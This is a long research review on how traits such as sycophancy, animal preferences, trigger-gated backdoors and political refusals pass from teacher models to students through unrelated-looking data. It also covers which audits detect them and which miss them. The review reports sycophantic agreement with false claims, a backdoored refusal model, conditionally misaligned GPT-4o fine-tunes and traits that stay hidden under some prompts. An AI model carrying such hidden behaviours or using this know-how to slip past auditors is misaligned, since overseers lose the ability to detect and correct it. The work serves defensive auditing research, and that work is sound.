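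SALVE did much worse when the teachers' preferences came from a learned steering vector added to their activations instead of a system prompt. It named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In 36 more, its candidates included a prompt with the right animal, but it chose another that predicted the data better. A single prompt may not be able to describe everything a steering vector does, let alone everything that months of training do to a commercial model.

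The experiment closest to the flattery case used preference data. The teacher, OLMo 2 1B, wrote none of the text but helped select it. It scored 740,000 pairs of existing replies by how much an instruction to be extremely sycophantic increased its preference for the better-rated reply. Training on 25,000 high-scoring pairs made five models more sycophantic, including four that didn't share OLMo 2 1B's weights.

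SALVE ran three times on these data with each of the five models. A language model then read each recovered prompt ten times and predicted how training might have changed the student. A second model judged whether any of the predictions described sycophancy. The success rate averaged 65 percent, ranging from 30 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 100 percent for OLMo 3 7B. One recovered prompt contained an instruction to "agree with every single thing I say", but another from the same data contained an instruction to be mean.

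On random pairs from the same collection, 14 of 15 recovered prompts scored zero for sycophancy. The exception was an empty prompt, for which the predictions matched sycophancy in four of ten readings. The model reading the prompts apparently often guessed sycophancy when given no text. An auditor who uses a language model to interpret SALVE's output should include empty prompts as controls, especially if the suspected trait is sycophancy.

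### Who could run these methods

| | Weight lens | STIFLE | SALVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the teacher | None | Replies on several kinds of tasks | Replies or preference pairs |
| Access to models | The student's weights and its base model | The base model, with enough computing power to fine-tune it many times | The weights of a base model |
| Result | A ranked list of words | A direction in the weights | A readable prompt |
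| Does it examine the suspect? | Yes | Only if the auditor edits the suspect's update | No |

None of these methods works from the assistant's replies alone, so the rival can't use them to accuse the assistant's developer. The developer could check its own product, using the weights, the base model and the replies it bought. An independent auditor could run the lens without anyone's cooperation if the student and its base model are both public.

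### Simple preferences, prompted teachers and LoRA

So far, the lens and STIFLE have mainly found preferences for things that a single word can name, such as "owl" and "purple", which have clear directions in the base model. Flattery is a way of treating the user, and it isn't obvious which word would rank first. "Excellent" and "agree" are plausible candidates, but a model that had only become more polite might produce them too. Only SALVE has been tested on sycophancy.

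Real models may also have many dispositions at once. *Diff Mining* (2026) mentions an auditing exercise in which teams were asked to find 52 hidden biases, and some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours. It also reports a warning from the developers of a related method that models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose are unrealistically easy to audit, and a student trained only on numbers from a teacher with a preference for owls is an extremely narrow case.

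The task is also easier when the teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, as it did in the lens and STIFLE experiments. SALVE succeeded in 18 of 20 runs with a system prompt, but in only 22 of 108 without one. The rival's model may well have learned its flattery in training, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. No one has repeated the lens or STIFLE experiments with a teacher that learned its trait in training.

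The third limit is that both the lens and STIFLE used students trained with LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning needs more data to pass on a trait. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with rank-1 LoRA named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed the preference on strongly. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists up to 40 times didn't have the same effect in high-rank LoRA students.

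Feng and colleagues also confirmed that Nief and colleagues had seen transfer peak at a middle rank only because they used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Constraining the student in other ways, such as by penalizing large changes to its weights, also strengthened transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change to the model, and that constraints favor simple changes.

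This matters because a simple change is easier for the lens to read. The lens still put the trait among the top ten English words for all 12 students at LoRA rank 64 and for 10 of 12 at rank 256. But Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on large amounts of data, unlike many of the successful LoRA runs, didn't appear to confine the change to a few directions. Full fine-tuning on that much data might therefore produce a student that has the trait but whose update the lens can't read, though no one has yet tried the lens on such a student.

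### A named trait is not a named source

Even a perfect reading would not show where the trait came from. The lens detects what training changed, and human-written text can change a model in the same direction as a teacher's outputs. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes similar methods for models fine-tuned without a teacher. One finds the main directions in the difference between two sets of weights. Another averages the difference in activations on unrelated text and translates it into words. If either method, or the lens, found flattery in the assistant, the developer's own preference data could still be the cause.

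The prompts SALVE recovers can name the wrong company. In the control runs on random preference pairs, two of the three prompts recovered with OLMo 3 7B began by saying that the model was DeepSeek R1, although the researchers hadn't selected the pairs for any connection to DeepSeek. They warn that SALVE's prompts can contain invented details and reflect the biases of the model that writes them. An auditor who took the name at face value would be accusing DeepSeek because of what may be a bias in OLMo.

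STIFLE comes closest to linking a trait to a teacher, since it computes a direction from that teacher's data and the direction worked on a student that was not used to compute it. An auditor with the assistant's weights and its base model could compute a direction from the rival's replies, remove it from the assistant's update and check whether the flattery disappeared. The auditor would then have to repeat this with replies from other flattering models. If those directions removed the flattery equally well, they would represent flattery in general, and the test would give no further reason to suspect the rival.

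## A sycophancy transfer that four audits missed

Sycophancy is harder to find than the one-word preferences that the weight lens and STIFLE mostly found, because it depends on what the user has just said. Madl tried audits on both kinds of trait, using one set of teachers that favored a single word and another that agreed with users' false claims. The audits mostly worked on the word preference but helped little with sycophancy.

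Madl's explanation is that the two traits depend on different parts of the network, or channels, to reach the student's behavior. The favored word depends on the output matrix, and sycophancy mostly on the layers before it. An audit that works for one trait can therefore fail for another in the same student.

### A favored word that passes through its neighbors

Madl fine-tuned small Pythia and Qwen teacher models until they gave an unusually high probability to one word, such as "seven" or "owl". A student then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on strings of random tokens. The training loss left out the favored word, so training never directly rewarded the student for making it more likely. The word's probability on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to around 0.5 in Pythia and 0.6 in Qwen. For ten brand names, the probability averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.09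 to 0.75.

The reason is token entanglement, the coupling between token scores already proposed as an explanation for the owl experiments. A token's logit is the dot product of its output vector (its row of the output matrix) and the hidden vector. Related words often have similar output vectors. For example, the nearest neighbors of "seven" are other number words.

In an invented two-dimensional example, "eight" has the output vector (0.8, 0.6), "seven" has (0.9, 0.4) and "window" has (−0.4, 0.9). A teacher that favors "seven" also gives "eight" extra probability. The student matches that extra probability by shifting its hidden vector by (2, 1), which raises the logit of "eight" by 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The same shift raises the logit of "seven" by 0.9 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, although the loss did not include that word, and raises the logit of "window" by only 0.1.

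Two experiments support this account. When Madl also left the favored word's 5, 20 or 100 nearest neighbors out of the loss, its probability fell from 0.49 to 0.33, 0.21 and 0.03, respectively. Leaving out the same number of random words of similar frequency made no difference. In the second experiment, Madl edited the favored word's output vector to remove the part it shared with its neighbors. The word's probability fell below 0.001, and the student still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

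Filtering a brand name out of the training targets therefore doesn't reliably filter out a preference for the brand. But this route is probably not the main one in the owl experiments, where removing entangled tokens left the preference intact. When Madl tried number lists from teachers with a favorite digit, the digit's probability in the student rose about 110-fold but reached only 0.017. The same edit to the output vector eliminated this gain. The geometry of the output vectors may also matter less in large models. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) found that the similarity between the output vectors of animals and numbers predicted behavior less well in Llama 3.1 70B than in a smaller version, though that experiment used prompts instead of distillation.

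### Scanning for words that have become too likely

Leaving a word out of the loss hides it from anyone who checks the training targets, but the finished student still gives it too much probability. Madl's scan looks for this excess:

1. The auditor trains control students in the same way on outputs of a teacher without the trait.
2. On neutral prompts, the auditor measures the probability that the suspect and the controls give to every token in the vocabulary.
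3. The auditor finds the token whose probability in the suspect is most unusual compared with the controls.
4. The suspect fails if its top token stands out more than the top tokens of nearly all the controls.

The last step is necessary because among 50,000 tokens, a few will always look unusual by chance.

The scan separated students that had a trait from controls with an AUROC of 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. The favored word was among the top five tokens for all 32 students, even after a single training step, when its probability had reached only about 0.0003.

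A larger run with 60 students and 30 controls again gave an AUROC of 0.999, but the word was in the top five only 80 percent of the time. All the misses involved the same word. The false positive rate was 6.7 percent, slightly above the 5 percent target, and with so few controls the true rate could be as high as about 20 percent.

These are excellent results for a method that needs neither the teacher nor its data. But the auditor needs probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which usually requires the weights, and must be able to reproduce the training recipe to make the controls. Madl also compared OLMo 2 1B Instruct with its base model, without such controls. The words that stood out included "always", "often", "usually" and "avoid", which look like ordinary chat-model habits. Without controls, an auditor could easily mistake these habits for an inherited trait.

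Like the weight lens, the scan identifies only the trait, not who wrote the training text.

### Coverage: comparing the first update with the teacher's change

Madl's second test, coverage, brings in the teacher. It builds on the argument that a student with the same starting weights takes its first step partly toward its teacher. If Δ is the change in the teacher's weights when it acquired the trait, and d₀ is the direction of the student's first update on the teacher's outputs, then

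coverage = cos(d₀, Δ) = d₀ · Δ / (‖d₀‖ ‖Δ‖).

Coverage measures how well the step is aimed, and an auditor can compute it before anyone trains the student.

Coverage predicted transfer very well in a toy experiment. The teacher was a small network that had learned to read handwritten digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to match a few of the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to the digits, on images of random noise. Students often learned to read digits anyway. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage had a rank correlation of 0.95 with digit accuracy, and it separated the conditions that transferred the skill from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.997. The size of the first update could not replace coverage as a predictor, because its correlation with accuracy was −0.36.

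Madl expected noise made only of fine detail to transfer little. But its coverage was 0.056, high for this experiment, which gave a predicted accuracy of 0.815. The student reached 0.825.

In the favored-word experiments, by contrast, low coverage was not a sign of safety. Madl trained a student from Pythia-410M-deduped, a separate training run of the same architecture, on outputs of a teacher built from the standard Pythia-410M. Coverage was 0.07, compared with 0.29 for a student that shared the teacher's base, yet the word passed at least as strongly to the student with the different base in all eight comparisons.

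Coverage fails here because it depends on the particular starting weights, while the channel needs only similar neighborhoods of words, which the separate runs had developed. The word also passed to RedPajama 3B, an independently trained model with the same tokenizer (the scheme that splits text into tokens). Tang and colleagues also found that traits can pass between separately trained models, especially when students learn from token probabilities, as Madl's did.

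Even among students that share the teacher's base model, coverage isn't dependable. Madl tested 50 words in each of two models, and coverage predicted which ones would pass with an AUROC of 0.94 in Pythia-1B but only 0.49 in Qwen, which is no better than chance.

Coverage was better at matching data to teachers. Madl took six teachers with different traits, computed the first update that each teacher's outputs would cause in a student, and compared each update with all six teachers' weight changes. In all six cases, the best-matching teacher had the trait that the student went on to acquire. The average cosine was 0.25 for the right teacher and 0.06 for the others. A random one-to-one matching would have a 1 in 720 chance of getting all six right.

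This result comes closest in the paper to tracing a trait to its teacher. To use the method, an auditor would need the teacher's outputs, the student's base model and every candidate teacher's weights from before and after it acquired its trait. The models' architectures would also have to be similar enough to compare. In the flattery dispute, the rival could supply this material for its own model, but its competitors probably wouldn't. Two flattering teachers might also have changed in similar directions, which would make them harder to tell apart than six teachers with different traits.

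### A teacher that agrees with false claims

For the second kind of trait, Madl trained Google's Gemma 3 1B to agree with factual claims whether or not they were true, and to answer neutrally when the user made no claim. The main measure was the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase in agreement with true ones, so a student that had only learned to say "yes" more often would score zero.

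The student learned from the teacher's token probabilities on new prompts that also contained claims. The loss excluded words that mark agreement or correction, such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong". The student still picked up about 0.63 of the teacher's effect (range 0.60 to 0.67 over three runs), compared with 0.77 when the loss included those words.

The effect persisted when Madl left out other words that could have carried the agreement, as "eight" did for "seven". Leaving out the neighbors of the marker words reduced the effect only to 0.59, and leaving out up to 1,000 words that predicted the teacher's stance didn't remove it. Training only the inner layers passed on 0.66 of the effect. Training only the output matrix passed on 0.21, even when Madl continued until the loss was equally low.

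Madl then swapped parts between the trained student and the original model. The student's inner layers combined with the original output matrix showed the whole effect, while the original inner layers combined with the student's output matrix showed almost none of it. This comparison is more convincing than the separate training runs because it doesn't depend on how easily each part can be trained.

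The inner layers also carried most of the effect in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 3B. A Mistral model, which was not told which claims were false, judged whether these models' freely written replies agreed with the user. Students with only their inner layers trained showed 0.82 of the teacher's effect in Gemma and 0.57 in Qwen, while those with only the output matrix trained showed none.

### What the four audits tested

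Madl reports that four audits missed behaviors carried by the inner layers. Madl ran only two of the audits directly on sycophancy, but ran all four on a backdoored model that refused harmless requests labeled "restricted" unless the prompt contained a secret trigger.

| Audit | Favored word | Sycophancy | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen before deployment | Coverage can mislead | Coverage slightly positive, but no usable threshold | Compared training the inner layers with training the output matrix |
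| Scan, then edit the flagged words | Finds and removes the trait | Flags the student, but the edit has no effect | Flags the student, but doesn't reveal the trigger |
| Search for a prompt that brings out the behavior | Not run | Not run | Fails |
| Even out the output vectors | Ruins the model | Not run | Ruins the model |

For sycophancy, coverage was between 0.04 and 0.09 whatever training data Madl used, and it didn't correlate with how much of the trait passed to the student. The teacher's direction was only a small part of what the student learned. After Madl removed that direction from the student's weight changes, 80 to 88 percent of the effect remained. Nobody has yet identified what causes the remaining effect.

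The scan showed that the sycophantic student was unusual, but an auditor would not learn from it how the student was unusual. No single word stands for "agree when the user is wrong", and editing the output vectors of the top-flagged words left the behavior unchanged.

The third audit was based on the assumption that a backdoored model would be easier than a clean one to make comply without the trigger. Madl optimized a set of adjustable input vectors, similar to SALVE's, to make each model comply with restricted requests. In Gemma, the backdoored student was harder to make comply, with an early compliance score of 0.31 against an average of 0.78 for clean controls. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the backdoored student's score was within the normal range. Madl didn't search for the trigger itself or examine the model's activations.

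The fourth audit was an attempted repair that made the output vectors less similar to one another. This should block any trait that spreads between words with similar vectors, even if the auditor doesn't know what the trait is. But the repair made the model useless before it removed even a preference for a particular word. It also acts on the output matrix, which sycophancy hardly depends on, so its failure is only weak evidence about sycophancy.

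Madl also tested the sycophantic student by comparing versions trained at high and low precision. Storing the weights at lower precision during training nearly eliminates the transfer of a favored word, and Madl expected sycophancy to drop in the same way. Instead, the high-precision student's agreement score was 0.79 lower than the low-precision student's. For four clean controls, the high-precision score was 2.3 to 3.7 higher. Madl counts the test as a failure because the predicted drop didn't occur. But the sycophantic student's difference was well outside the controls' range, so a test for differences in either direction might have flagged it. Four controls are too few to tell, and an auditor who already measures agreement with false claims has little need for an indirect test.

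So the audits failed to identify an unknown trait, not to confirm a suspected one. The Mistral judge's results show that anyone who suspected sycophancy could have found it by making false claims to the students. In the flattery dispute the trait is already known, and none of the three other audits compares the student with a teacher.

### How far the result extends

The sycophancy experiments used models with 1 to 4 billion weights and only about 20 held-out facts. The repetition across model families is reassuring, and Madl has released most of the code, but Madl is the sole author, so the measures and controls reflect one researcher's choices.

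The larger limitation is that the training prompts contained the same kind of factual claims as the test, and the student saw the teacher's probabilities for every word outside the excluded set. This is much closer to ordinary distillation with some words missing than to acquiring a preference for owls from number sequences. Madl says the gap between this setup and transfer through fully unrelated data is unmeasured.

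*Beyond Owls* partly fills that gap by showing that a backdoor can pass through number lists, so unrelated data can carry a conditional behavior. The result was fragile, though. The backdoor passed when LoRA changed only the attention layers, but when LoRA of the same rank changed all the layers in both teacher and student, at most 1 percent of replies were in French. *Beyond Owls* cites Madl's sycophancy result but doesn't repeat the audits.

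The best independent evidence that sycophancy can pass through neutral-looking text comes from preference training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models factual questions, then challenged their correct answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?" The share of answers that switched from right to wrong rose from 12 percent after supervised fine-tuning to 32 percent after direct preference optimization.

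About half of the preference data consists of Qwen pairs, in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred replies and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Qwen3 32B gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels, so that the smaller model's replies were preferred, the rate was 0.6 percent.

They also trained 15 students on replies from different pairs of teachers. The log ratio ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the rates at which the preferred and rejected teachers give in, explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. This supports the causal claim directly, because the prompts and base model stayed the same while the teachers changed. It doesn't fully isolate sycophancy, because larger models were often both more sycophantic and more capable, and the students may have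 been responding partly to some other difference between large and small models. Comparing equally capable teachers with different levels of sycophancy would help settle this.

The training text showed almost no sign of sycophancy. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. A language model that judged all the pairs found agreement with the user in 5.9 percent of preferred replies and 6.4 percent of rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible for the students' sycophancy didn't reduce it.

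These results make it more plausible that the Qwen models caused the rise in agreement that Parikh found at the preference stage of OLMo 3.1 32B. However, Blank, Ying and colleagues used the 7B model and a different measure. For the 7B model, Parikh found a rise during supervised fine-tuning, so agreeing with a stated preference and giving in to pushback may well have different causes.

An auditor of the flattering assistant should therefore ask which models wrote the rejected replies as well as the preferred ones. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase that preference training did. If the assistant's developer used the rival's replies as the preferred ones in preference training, how much flattery the assistant picked up could depend as much on the model that wrote the rejected replies as on the rival.

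## Ten generations of students: a trait that is present but not expressed

Testing Madl's students with false claims easily revealed their sycophancy, but other students show a teacher's trait under one system prompt and answer normally under another, even when neither prompt is related to the trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in chains of models, each trained on the outputs of the one before. Such chains could matter in the flattery dispute because the rival may have picked up its own flattery from another company's model.

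### Ten students in a row

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base model and repeated this procedure with three random seeds:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on 90 questions and answers. Every answer names the owl. This copy is the teacher, or generation zero.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of numbers, and a filter removes every reply that contains anything but digits and punctuation.
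3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining lists. This is generation one.
4. Generation one writes the lists for generation two, and so on up to generation ten.

Every student started from the original weights, so only numbers passed from one generation to the next. All training used Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud.

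At each generation, the researchers took two measurements using the same 20 questions, such as which species a podcast episode should cover. One was the share of replies that mention an owl, based on a keyword search. A reply can mention an owl without expressing a preference for owls, but a human annotator checked 340 replies and agreed with the keyword result on all of them.

The other reading was an activation probe, which measures whether a student's internal activations have moved in the same direction as those of owl-loving teachers. Let h(M, q) be model M's activations in one layer at the last token of prompt q. For each teacher r, the researchers averaged the change from the base model over 20 separate prompts:

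dᵣ = average over q of [h(teacher r, q) − h(base, q)].

To score models in line 1, they added the changes of the other two lines' teachers and scaled the result to length 1:

v̂ = (d₂ + d₃) / ‖d₂ + d₃‖.

A model's score is its own change from the base, projected onto this direction:

π(M, q) = v̂ · [h(M, q) − h(base, q)].

In an invented two-dimensional example, d₂ = (2, 5) and d₃ = (4, 3), so v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). If line 1's teacher has moved by (5, 6), it scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8. A student that has moved by (3, 1) scores 2.6, a third as much. Line 1's teacher isn't used to compute v̂, so the direction doesn't include that teacher's own quirks.

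### How fast the preference faded

All replies from the three teachers named the owl. The rate fell to 55.6 percent in generation one and 21.1 percent in generation ten, while the base model never named the owl in 300 replies. The rate fell most at the first step, but that was also the only step where the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

The probe score fell more slowly. In layer 24 of 28, generation ten still had 57.5 percent of its teachers' score. If the trend continued, each doubling of the chain's length would lower the score by only about 7 percent. Ten generations are too few to show whether the behavior eventually disappears or levels off.

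One of the two control lines skipped the owl training and ran for two generations, and its probe scores stayed close to zero. The other began with an owl-loving teacher that mostly answered the number task in words. Only 444 of its 30,000 replies passed the filter, and its students didn't pick up the preference.

That failure affects how far the main figures generalize. Eight teachers trained with the same recipe all named the owl in every reply, yet the share of their number lists that survived the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. The researchers fixed one of the three seeds in advance and chose the other two because most of their teachers' lists survived. The decay from 55.6 to 21.1 percent therefore comes from three favorable chains, and a randomly chosen teacher might well do worse. When the researchers cut a successful teacher's data to 444 lists, its students' owl rate on an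 older set of questions fell from 36.7 to 3.9 percent.

Traits also tend to fade or hold steady when the training text displays them openly. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found this for seven traits, including sycophancy, when every generation restarted from the same initial model. When the researchers instead kept training the same weights to prefer the model's latest replies to the initial model's, some traits, such as superstitious optimism, grew reliably. They didn't test sycophancy in that setup. But if the assistant's developer updates its model in a similar way, a little inherited flattery could have grown into a lot, and its present strength would be weak evidence of how much came from the rival.

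### Removing the system prompt

The researchers then tested generation ten under three system prompts:

| System prompt during the test | Replies naming the owl, out of 60 per line | Questions with a positive probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, as in training | 12, 11 and 15 | 20 of 20 in every line |
| One that introduces the model as ChatGPT | 1, 0 and 2 | 20 of 20 in every line |
| Empty | 0, 0 and 0 | 20 of 20 in every line |

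Under the empty prompt, the three teachers still named the owl in 75 to 87 percent of their replies, so that prompt doesn't stop models in general from talking about owls. Both control lines scored about zero under it, which shows that not every fine-tuned model gets a positive score there.

To test whether the students' internal changes could produce the behavior, the researchers measured how each generation-ten student's activations differed on average from the base model's under the default prompt. They then scaled this difference to a fixed strength and added it to the base model's activations as it wrote. At the highest strength they report in detail, the base model named the owl in 21.1 percent of its replies with the default prompt and 18.9 percent with an empty one. The students never named it with an empty prompt. When the researchers instead added the differences measured in the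 control lines' students at that strength, the base model never named the owl.

This is good evidence that the students' training left an owl preference in the weights. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside a student when the prompt is empty, because the researchers measured the direction under the default prompt. With an empty prompt, the probe score drops to about 30 percent of its value under the default prompt, so the signal may be too weak to affect the replies.

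A positive score alone is also weak evidence that a student carries the trait. In layer 24, the silent students scored between 26 and 31 under the empty prompt. The generation-ten student in the failed control line scored about 25 under the default prompt, although the preference never reached that line and steering with its direction had no effect. The researchers also built a decoy direction from two sets of questions about dolphins, and their students scored positively on it.

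An internal signal can also track a subject without showing whether the model likes or dislikes it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait. For owls and crimson, the shift was about as large when the teacher's trait was hatred as when it was love.

### How the prompt switches a preference on

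Nief and colleagues had already found the same dependence in single-step experiments. The table shows how often students trained under Qwen's default prompt named the target animal, at the LoRA rank where each preference transferred best:

| Animal and LoRA rank | Base model | Same prompt as in training | Empty prompt | ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf, rank 32 | 8.9% | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
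| Owl, rank 64 | 1.3% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Eagle, rank 128 | 4.7% | 71.9% | 7.9% | 11.7% |
| Cat, rank 8 | 9.5% | 39.0% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

The 12.9 percent for wolves may just be what an empty prompt produces, rather than a small remnant of the preference. A student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under the ChatGPT prompt named the wolf 13.0 percent of the time when tested with an empty prompt. The same student named it 95.7 percent of the time under the ChatGPT prompt, but only 0.7 percent under Qwen's default prompt, the obvious choice for an auditor. That is far less often than the base model did.

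Nief and colleagues traced the switch to particular tokens by turning the LoRA changes on and off at different positions in the text. Most of the preference remained when the changes were active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and it almost vanished when they were active everywhere except at that word. When they trained owl and wolf students with an empty system prompt, the formatting tokens that mark the turns of a chat served as the switch instead.

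It is hard to predict which prompts will work. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt used for training and testing raised the wolf rate at rank 32 from 50.4 to 74.4 percent. The same replacement reduced the cat rate at rank 8 from 39.0 to 0.7 percent.

### Testing a model in more than one context

Failing to find a trait under one prompt therefore doesn't show that the model lacks it. A regulator who tested the flattering assistant through an interface without the developer's system prompt might find no flattery, while customers of the finished product saw it every day. The developer could also rewrite the system prompt, see the flattery disappear and wrongly conclude that the trait was no longer in the weights.

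The format of a question can matter as much as the system prompt. Egan and colleagues trained student models on step-by-step reasoning from teacher models with a preference for animals. The students showed little of this preference on the usual questions, but more when the questions asked for reasoning in the same format as the training data.

A trait can also be present but not expressed when it doesn't come from hidden signals in numbers. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, these models gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format similar to the code data, a model trained with only 20 percent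 insecure code gave such answers 22.3 percent of the time. Some of this conditional behavior also remained after training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations.

An auditor with only black-box access should therefore repeat the test with the developer's system prompt if it is available, the base model's default prompt, an empty prompt and a few prompts that give the model other names. The questions should also resemble the data the student probably trained on, such as requests for business advice in the flattery case. If the interface doesn't let users set a system prompt, the auditor can try putting the prompt text at the start of the user's message. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, this gave an owl rate of 52.4 percent at rank 64, compared with 21.4 percent when the same text was in the system prompt. It was less effective for wolves at rank 32, where the rate was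 30.6 percent.

Testing in more contexts also raises the chance of a false accusation. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests, each with a false positive rate of 5 percent, the chance that at least one flags an innocent model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The threshold has to account for the number of tests. The auditor also needs a separate baseline for each context, because a prompt can change a model's favorite animal even if the model inherited nothing from a teacher. And since nobody can try every prompt, the trait could still be present even if a broad set of tests finds nothing.

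### What the probe requires

The probe could reduce this uncertainty, but few auditors could use it. It requires the weights of both the suspect model and its base model, as well as teachers known to carry the trait, so an auditor must already have guessed which trait to look for. The probe also doesn't identify the source, since Vo and colleagues deliberately built the direction from teachers that the student had never learned from.

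An auditor can also steer the base model with the suspect's own change from the base. This requires no teacher, but the auditor still has to choose prompts for measuring the change and recognize the trait in the output. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) instead estimated the direction from the teacher's data. They froze the base model and trained a single vector to help it predict a steered teacher's number lists. The trained vector closely matched the one used to steer the teacher, and when they added it to the model on neutral prompts, another language model could describe the bias from the output. This was a favorable case because the teacher's bias came from a single vector.

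Vo and colleagues tested one harmless preference in one model with one LoRA recipe. It is disputed whether LoRA is needed at all, and it is unclear whether the probe would work for flattery.

### Does an unexpressed trait count as inherited?

The generation-ten students should probably count as having inherited the owl preference, even though it appears only under some prompts. A disposition can depend on circumstances, and these students named the owl in about a fifth of their replies under Qwen's default prompt.

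A model that has an internal trace of its teacher but never shows the trait is a different case. Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, which have no recognizable meaning, and the students' activations still moved in the same direction as their teachers'. The same happened with vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang that were too weak to change the teachers' style much. It would be odd to call what these students acquired a trait.

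Small changes in probability are a borderline case. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students on scores from a judge model with a favorite animal. In four settings with a Llama student, the student's probabilities shifted toward the judge's animal, but its choices hardly changed.

A sensible standard for accusing a developer would require a realistic prompt that brings out the trait in the student but not in a control student. An internal signal without such behavior could support the training claim and justify more testing, but it would not prove the trait claim. A developer choosing a teacher should be more cautious, because a model that never shows the preference might still pass it on. Nobody has yet tested this by continuing one of these chains past the point where the keyword count under the training prompt reaches zero.

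## Political refusals in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: did they come from the teacher?

DeepSeek-R1 can be used to test the causal claim outside the laboratory. It refuses or deflects many questions about Chinese politics, and its weights are public, as are those of its six distilled students and the Qwen and Llama models they started from. R1 is undisputedly the teacher, and the likelihood tests described earlier also point to it. The open questions are whether the students also refuse such questions and, if they do, whether R1's text is the reason.

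### What R1 does

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on sensitive Chinese topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. It dropped every question that any of three other models flagged as unsafe and, of the rest, kept the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. On these questions, R1 skipped its usual reasoning. It gave a stock statement favorable to China in 97.3 percent of cases and refused outright in only 2.7 percent, so an auditor who counted only refusals would miss most of the trait.

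Some of what users see does not come from the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's programming interface, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of a reply. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), R1 answered questions on China differently from the other models, but a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not.

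Still, at least part of the behavior is in the weights. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike ran R1 without any outside filter and asked it to write software for various organizations. R1 refused 45 percent of the requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, often after planning the code in its reasoning.

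### Whether the students do it too

Published tests disagree sharply. Naseh and colleagues gave all 10,030 prompts to the six students, which refused or deflected 0.15 to 0.30 percent of them, or about 15 to 30 prompts each. Most of these were about the Tiananmen Square massacre. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this work as showing that R1's censorship transfers to distilled models, a much stronger claim than the counts support.

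Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found far more refusals in three of the same students. They used 1,455 politically sensitive prompts from two public collections and 513 harmful requests for comparison.

| Student | Refused sensitive prompts | Refused harmful requests | Skipped reasoning on sensitive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 25% | 7% | 60% |
| Qwen 7B | 32% | 23% | 75% |
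| Qwen 32B | 44% | 26% | 75% |

The students skipped reasoning in nearly all of their refusals. They also skipped it on another 33 to 44 percent of the sensitive prompts, which they answered without a refusal phrase, often in line with official positions.

The choice of prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Naseh and colleagues removed questions that other models flagged as unsafe. They also found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 percent of a public set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese politics, many of which were requests for something harmful. But the students in the table refused ordinary harmful requests less often than political ones, so harmfulness alone can't account for their refusals.

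Prompt formatting could matter more. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt with the marker that opens the model's reasoning. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after that marker, which pushes the model to reason. Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice on sampling temperature. If they also followed its advice on the line break, they may have suppressed the behavior they were looking for. When they made R1 itself start reasoning by supplying an opening phrase, it fully answered 97.86 percent of the prompts it had previously refused or deflected.

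There is less evidence on the Llama students. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) made models start listing forbidden topics, then tested each topic with several requests. They counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the time. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student refused topics that Llama 3.3 70B did not, such as Taiwan, protests and censorship. CrowdStrike also tested this student and reported that its findings on R1 largely applied to the student too, but gave no figures.

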